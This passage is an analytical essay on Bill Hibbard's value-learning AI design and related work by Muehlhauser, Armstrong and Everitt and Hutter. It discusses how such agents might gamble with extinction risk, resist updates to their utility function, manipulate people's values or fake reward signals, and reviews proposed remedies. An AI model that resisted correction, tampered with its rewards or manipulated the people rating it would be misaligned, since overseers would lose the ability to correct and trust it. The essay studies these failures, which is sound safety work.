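The function f in equation 12 has to rise over the whole range from 0 to 1, but less and less steeply, so raising a low rating adds more to the total than raising a high one by the same amount. Hibbard doesn't choose a particular function, but f(x) = log2(1 + x), which is 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, meets his conditions.

| Ratings | Plain average | Average of f |
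|---|---|---|
| Two people at 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.585 |
| One at 0.2, one at 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.556 |
| Ten people at 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.585 |
| Nine at 0.8, one at 0 | 0.720 | 0.763 |

With two people, f breaks the tie in favour of equality, but with ten the agent still prefers a future that gives one person the lowest possible rating and everyone else 0.8 to one that gives everyone 0.5. Under this f, it has that preference whenever fewer than about 31 percent of people are left at 0, compared with 37.5 percent under a plain average. A more sharply curved f would lower that threshold, but no function Hibbard allows can reduce it to zero. Because f always rises, f(0.8) is greater than f(0.5), so if the minority is small enough, its loss can't outweigh everyone else's gain.

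Hibbard considers protecting the minority with a rule based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. The agent would judge each future by the lowest rating anyone gives it, and so would choose the future that all ten people rate at 0.5. Hibbard rejects this rule partly because even the most progressive societies do not help only their worst-off members. The rule would also fail if one person rated every future at 0, since the agent would have no reason to prefer any action. He presents f as a compromise and compares it to progressive taxation. He acknowledges that danger remains, noting that the Nazis came to power in a democracy and that slavery lasted for decades under the American constitution.

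A decent majority might protect the minority anyway, by giving low ratings to futures in which other people suffer. Whether they could do so depends on what they are rating, which the Oxford paper describes inconsistently. In explaining equation 10, it uses πm to request a value for hd(z'), the person's own interactions with the world, but describes the answer as a value for "the world of z'". If people rate only their own lives, a stranger's misery lowers the score only through that stranger's rating.

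### Hibbard's later judgements

Hibbard expanded the design in chapter 7 of his book, first released in 2014, and added a third stage in chapter 8. In that stage, the designers force upgrades, damage and self-protective actions on the acting agent so that it can learn how these affect its utility before it may choose freely.

*"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard, 2019) compares the Oxford paper with *Human Compatible*, a book by the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell. Russell proposes three principles: a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what they are, and it should learn about them ultimately from human behaviour. Hibbard found all three in his own design, along with a counterpart to Russell's suggestion that people could watch films of possible future lives and say which they preferred. He took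 the agreement as "a form of vindication" for a paper that had been "largely forgotten" since it won its prize. But he called f "a hack", though he saw no good theoretical alternative, and he considered it a weakness that the paper had not cited research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from what they do. Such methods might have provided a check on the ratings, since they use people's behaviour as well as their answers to questions.

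The two designs differ more on uncertainty than Hibbard suggests. Russell's machine is still unsure what people want while it acts, which gives it a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off. Hibbard replies that his machine knows nothing about human preferences until it has learned its model, and that Bayesian logic then leaves some probability on every logically possible preference. But equation 6 keeps only one program, so any uncertainty about what people value has to come from within q0, and a preference that q0 rules out gets no weight. If q0 is wrong about what someone values, πm has no rival model that would give it a reason to check. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, designed Scientist AI to hold many competing hypotheses at once.

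## Do learned human values rule out dangerous instrumental actions?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Hibbard replies that an agent built on equations 1 to 3 has no drives that could conflict with its goal. It has only a utility function, a model of the world, and actions it picks because they score best. It would therefore do something harmful, such as taking computers away from people, only if that raised its utility. If utility rises with human health and well-being, he argues, the agent has no motive for actions that reduce them.

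Hibbard does not think a different kind of agent would escape this description either. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a utility function can express any preferences that obey a few basic axioms. An agent with such preferences would do worse by its own standards if it did anything other than maximise expected utility.

This reply corrects the mistaken idea that a machine with good values must struggle against an urge to seize power, but Bostrom had rejected that idea too. He and Omohundro claimed that gathering resources raises utility for most utility functions, and the new name doesn't affect that claim. Hibbard's book contains a good example. In 1980 he wrote a program that learned to play the board game Othello. It improved greatly once he let it consider how many moves it had available compared with its opponent. After that, nobody in his department could beat it, and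 people often found that they had only one or two legal moves left. The program restricted their moves because this helped it win, without having any urge to restrict them.

So the answer depends on the utility function, and one that rises with human well-being can still allow harm. A total of many people's ratings over many years can go up while some people suffer, or while everyone suffers briefly. Hibbard therefore needed a more specific argument for the worst case.

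### The extinction argument

The argument takes up only a few lines of the Oxford paper. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every sane person gives human extinction a rating close to the minimum.
2. The second-stage agent πm averages people's ratings, so its utility function also puts extinction close to the minimum.
3. πm takes an instrumental action only to raise its utility.
4. Therefore no unintended instrumental action will cause human extinction.

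Hibbard adds that, for similar reasons, πm will not take any unintended instrumental action that a large majority of people abhor.

The first premise can be slightly false without much effect on the result. If 2 percent of people rated extinction at 1 and everyone else rated it at 0, the average would be only 0.02. It matters more that people only view a future briefly, without living in it. Someone who explores a quiet forest in the display might rate it highly without realising that nobody is left alive. In the book, Hibbard argues that people as a whole will still give low ratings to catastrophes they see. This is plausible for a ruined city, but less so for a disaster that leaves no trace in the part of the world they visit. Designers could have πm output the number of people alive, but equation 10 doesn't require it.

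The third premise is about what πm expects, which depends on the learned model q0. If q0 wrongly predicts that a new microbe is harmless, πm may release it even though πm rates extinction at 0. The history used to learn q0 contains no human extinctions, so the model has to extrapolate to the events that matter most. Hibbard's book explicitly assumes that πm will predict accurately, because the AI that worries people is AI with better models of the world than ours. But such a model could still be wrong about something no one has ever observed.

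Even with a perfect model and honest ratings, the conclusion doesn't follow for actions that might cause extinction but aren't certain to. Suppose πm can keep the world as it is or take a gamble that either kills everyone at once or permanently improves life. Everyone rates extinction at 0, and f(x) = log2(1 + x), as in the earlier examples. πm gambles whenever the risk of extinction is below the figure in the last column.

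| Everyone's rating of the safe future | Everyone's rating if the gamble succeeds | Highest extinction risk πm accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 37% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 8.4% |
| 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.8% |

The modelled people rate one future at a time and never the gamble itself, so people who would be horrified by a 37 percent risk cannot express that. Equations 2 and 8 weigh the possible futures instead. πm would refuse a one-in-a-million risk of extinction only if success were rated better than not gambling by less than a millionth of the gap between success and extinction, and nobody can give ratings that precise.

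Timing causes a similar problem. With γ = 0.99, an extra 0.01 of utility at every step for the next 500 steps outweighs extinction at the end of them for πm. With a γ closer to 1, which Hibbard recommends, extinction would have to be further away for the same gain to outweigh it, but small lasting gains would also outweigh brief horrors more easily. At 0.99, a permanent gain of 0.01 that starts one step from now is worth 0.99 in total. That outweighs a single step at utility 0 instead of 0.8, so an action that everyone abhors while it is happening can still increase total utility.

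Hibbard introduces the argument by admitting that he "cannot offer a proof that πm avoids all unintended behaviors." He does have good reason to expect πm to avoid an imminent extinction that it predicts with near certainty and that people can recognise in the display, as long as it has a tolerable alternative. There would be no such reason to expect this of Bostrom's machine for calculating pi.

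### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

Hibbard had made an earlier form of the argument to Luke Muehlhauser in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, which ran from April to July 2012. He claimed that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn what people value. Muehlhauser objected that capability does not imply motivation and that billions of possible goal systems would lead to human extinction. He compared getting the first superintelligence to learn human values and serve them to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

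Hibbard accepted that it was hard to turn people's values into a single utility function. But he wrote in May that every reasonable person gives extinction "maximally negative" utility, so a broad range of solutions would avoid it. That left open Muehlhauser's question of how to get a machine to maximise anything built from human values in the first place. The Oxford paper offers an answer. In equation 12 people's ratings are the agent's only source of utility, so πm can't learn the ratings and remain indifferent to them. Muehlhauser thought most of the difficulty lay in a separate problem, which was whether anyone could build a machine that really maximises equation 12.

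In June Muehlhauser disputed the premise about extinction. He argued that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that some people would even prefer a painless extinction to the present state of the world, including many negative utilitarians, who want above all to minimise suffering. He cited the philosopher David Benatar's book *Better Never to Have Been*. Hibbard replied that people prefer death mainly under duress, which a powerful AI could relieve, and that Benatar's book does not accurately express the values natural selection has given us. Muehlhauser asked whether "human values" then excluded conclusions that people reach by reflection, and Hibbard did not answer directly. Hibbard did change "maximally" to "nearly maximal", and the weaker claim remains in the Oxford paper as "nearly minimal value", on a scale where 0 is the worst rating.

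Averaging handles Benatar's readers as long as they are few. Fates worse than death are a bigger problem, because the word "nearly" allows some outcomes to be rated lower than extinction. If πm could only choose between extinction, rated at 0.02, and endless torture, rated at 0.01, it would choose extinction under equation 3. Many people might agree with that choice, but it contradicts the claim that πm will never make it.

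Muehlhauser also asked whether infants, people with severe brain damage, and minds copied onto a computer count as human. The Oxford paper avoids this question by having the designers list in advance the people whose ratings count. Muehlhauser's last point was that people could survive and still hate the result. An AI might lobotomise them, keep them in zoos, or leave them on the ground attached to drips that keep them happy. Hibbard ended the dialogue without answering this point, but he had already said that his claim concerned only extinction and agreed that a badly specified utility function would be dangerous. His rating method offers more protection here than a written rule would, because a modelled person can give a zoo a low rating even if nobody thought to forbid zoos.

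Hibbard himself pointed out that some groups of people want to subjugate or exterminate others, and he thought this was the hardest problem in turning people's values into a utility function. He thought the AI's designers might need "semantic surgery" to filter such wishes out of the values it used. The Oxford paper contains no such filter, and its Equation 12 averages everyone's ratings, including the hateful ones.

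### Why an agent would keep its goals

Omohundro's list of drives included preserving one's goals, and here Hibbard's mathematics supports him. In the companion article, Hibbard describes a self-modifying agent as a policy π. Given a history h, it returns both an action a' and the policy π' that the agent will use next. Its value is:

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π', ha')

v(π, ha) = sum over o of ρ(o | ha) · v(π, hao)

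The best policy, π*, always picks the action and successor with the highest value, and keeps itself if there is a tie. Proposition 4 shows by contradiction that it never chooses another policy as its successor. Suppose it did, because another policy was worth strictly more. That policy would still have to be worth more than π* after at least one possible observation. Both would then face the same history, with the same u and γ, so the difference could only come from the action and successor each picked next. But π* picks the best pair by definition, so the other policy can't do better.

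This is reassuring if the present utility function is right. If it contains a mistake, the agent will want to keep the mistake.

People's values also change, and πm begins with the values of those alive when it starts work. In the Oxford paper, Hibbard therefore has πm relearn its model from its latest history, perhaps at every step. He concludes that it should also periodically relearn people's values and update the list of people. Those already on the list would decide by consensus who else is human. He explains that Proposition 4 allows these updates because it covers only changes that the agent chooses. The designers would build the updates into the agent's definition, so the updates would happen whether or not they raised expected utility under the current utility function.

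Hibbard concedes that letting the utility function evolve could be risky, but he doesn't explain how in the paper. In the book, he decides that never updating it would be worse, since nobody today would want to be governed by the prejudices of past centuries.

The proof itself implies that an agent that foresees an update to its utility function has a reason to prevent it, because its successor will pursue something else. Equations 1 to 3 do not show this incentive because they assume that the agent will use the same utility function forever. A machine whose learned model included its own computer would know that this assumption is false. It might disable the update, or allow it but stop people from changing their minds, so that the new values matched the old. Equation 10 removed the incentive to make people easier to please, but it does not protect against either action.

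### Two ways to corrupt learning

Armstrong (2015) studied this conflict in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, using a deliberately absurd example. An agent can bake one cake or kill three people. It thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be what it should value, and it can ask its programmers which is right. If it doesn't ask, it will kill three people, which is worth 1.5 under its current mixture of values. If it asks, it has an even chance of baking a cake (worth 0.5) or killing three people (worth 1.5), for an average of 1, so it prefers not to ask.

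The agent does better if it judges each outcome by the values it will hold at the time. Asking is then worth 2, the average of one cake and three deaths, so it asks. But if it already knows that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, against 1.5 for not asking, so it avoids the question. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would scheme to get the answer "cake". Armstrong calls this manipulation of one's own learning "motivated value selection".

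Everitt and Hutter describe the same dilemma for agents that learn a utility function from reward. An agent that plans by today's beliefs about its goal has reason to avoid learning, and in the extreme case would remove its own ability to learn. One that plans by tomorrow's beliefs has reason to fake the evidence. Their Example 18 shows the second failure in a chess game, where the agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It considers two possible utility functions:

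| Utility function | Prior probability | Neutral position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can also set its reward signal to any value. If it plays honestly for the neutral position, it gets 0 under both functions. If it loses on purpose and sets the signal to 1, the evidence seems to rule out u1, which would have given −1. The agent becomes certain of u2, under which a loss is worth 1. It therefore prefers faking the signal, which it values at 1, to playing honestly, which it values at 0.

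Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict which actions the agent may take. In every state an action might lead to, each reward must be exactly as probable as the agent's current beliefs about its utility function imply. After a loss, those beliefs give a reward of 1 a probability of 1/3, but tampering would make that reward certain, so the rule forbids tampering. The agent may lose without tampering, but this has an expected value of −1/3, so it tries not to lose. The agent can still learn from what it observes. In their analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change your belief that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

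They proved that under this rule the agent gains nothing by shifting its own beliefs, and they tested the rule in a small simulation with 20 states. An ordinary reward-driven agent always chose a state with a faked maximum reward, while the restricted agent kept to permitted actions, which in most settings involved no tampering. The proof covers one action followed by one reward. It assumes that at least one permitted action exists and that the agent's two sets of probabilities agree when nobody has tampered. The rule also can't stop other people from tampering or catch every harmless-looking fake. For example, in the neutral position the agent could fix its reward at 0 and pass the test, because it expected 0 anyway.

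The rule only partly fits Hibbard's problem. It assumes a fixed true utility function that the agent learns about, whereas πm has to relearn values because people change. An agent that alters people's values may still report the new values accurately.

Armstrong's first condition similarly requires that no action change the agent's average expectation of what its values will turn out to be, even given some further fact. Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that met this condition, so he also proposed compensating the agent at each update. When its utility function changes from u to v, the compensation subtracts the utility it expects from v and adds the utility it would have expected had it kept u. The agent then has no reason to seek or resist the change. But such an agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and it may also fail to protect the machinery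 that updates its values.

### Hibbard's later repair

Hibbard's book, first released in 2014, describes the problem as "an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition". In the November 2015 edition, Hibbard cites Armstrong's term but prefers this wider description, because an agent that maximises utility under any constraint has a reason to remove the constraint. The same concern could apply to Everitt and Hutter's rule if the agent acts more than once.

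Hibbard's solution is to stop the agent from planning ahead with a fixed utility function. The book's "self-modeling agent" uses its record to calculate how valuable each past action turned out to be, and learns from this to predict the value of its next action. It scores each action by the values people held just before the action. Because those values change over the record, the agent learns the procedure for updating them as part of what makes an action valuable, and the updates no longer conflict with what it is trying to maximise.

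To discourage the agent from manipulating people, Hibbard adds a test. The agent compares how people as they were before an action and as they would be after it would rate the same events. If the later ratings are higher, the agent treats this as a sign that the action changed the people doing the rating, and scores the action 0. Hibbard offers three versions of the test. The strictest allows no increase at any later time, and the other two use the average or the trend.

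The test doesn't distinguish manipulation from education. A school that taught people to enjoy music they had once dismissed would fail, because it would raise their ratings of the same concerts. Yet Hibbard expects an AI with human values to educate people, and expects this to change their values. He also has no proof that the repaired agent will keep to its designers' intentions. The agent has to approximate its equations, and its surroundings can damage or alter it, so Proposition 4 no longer applies. He proposes instead to estimate and minimize the probability that such an agent will depart from its design.
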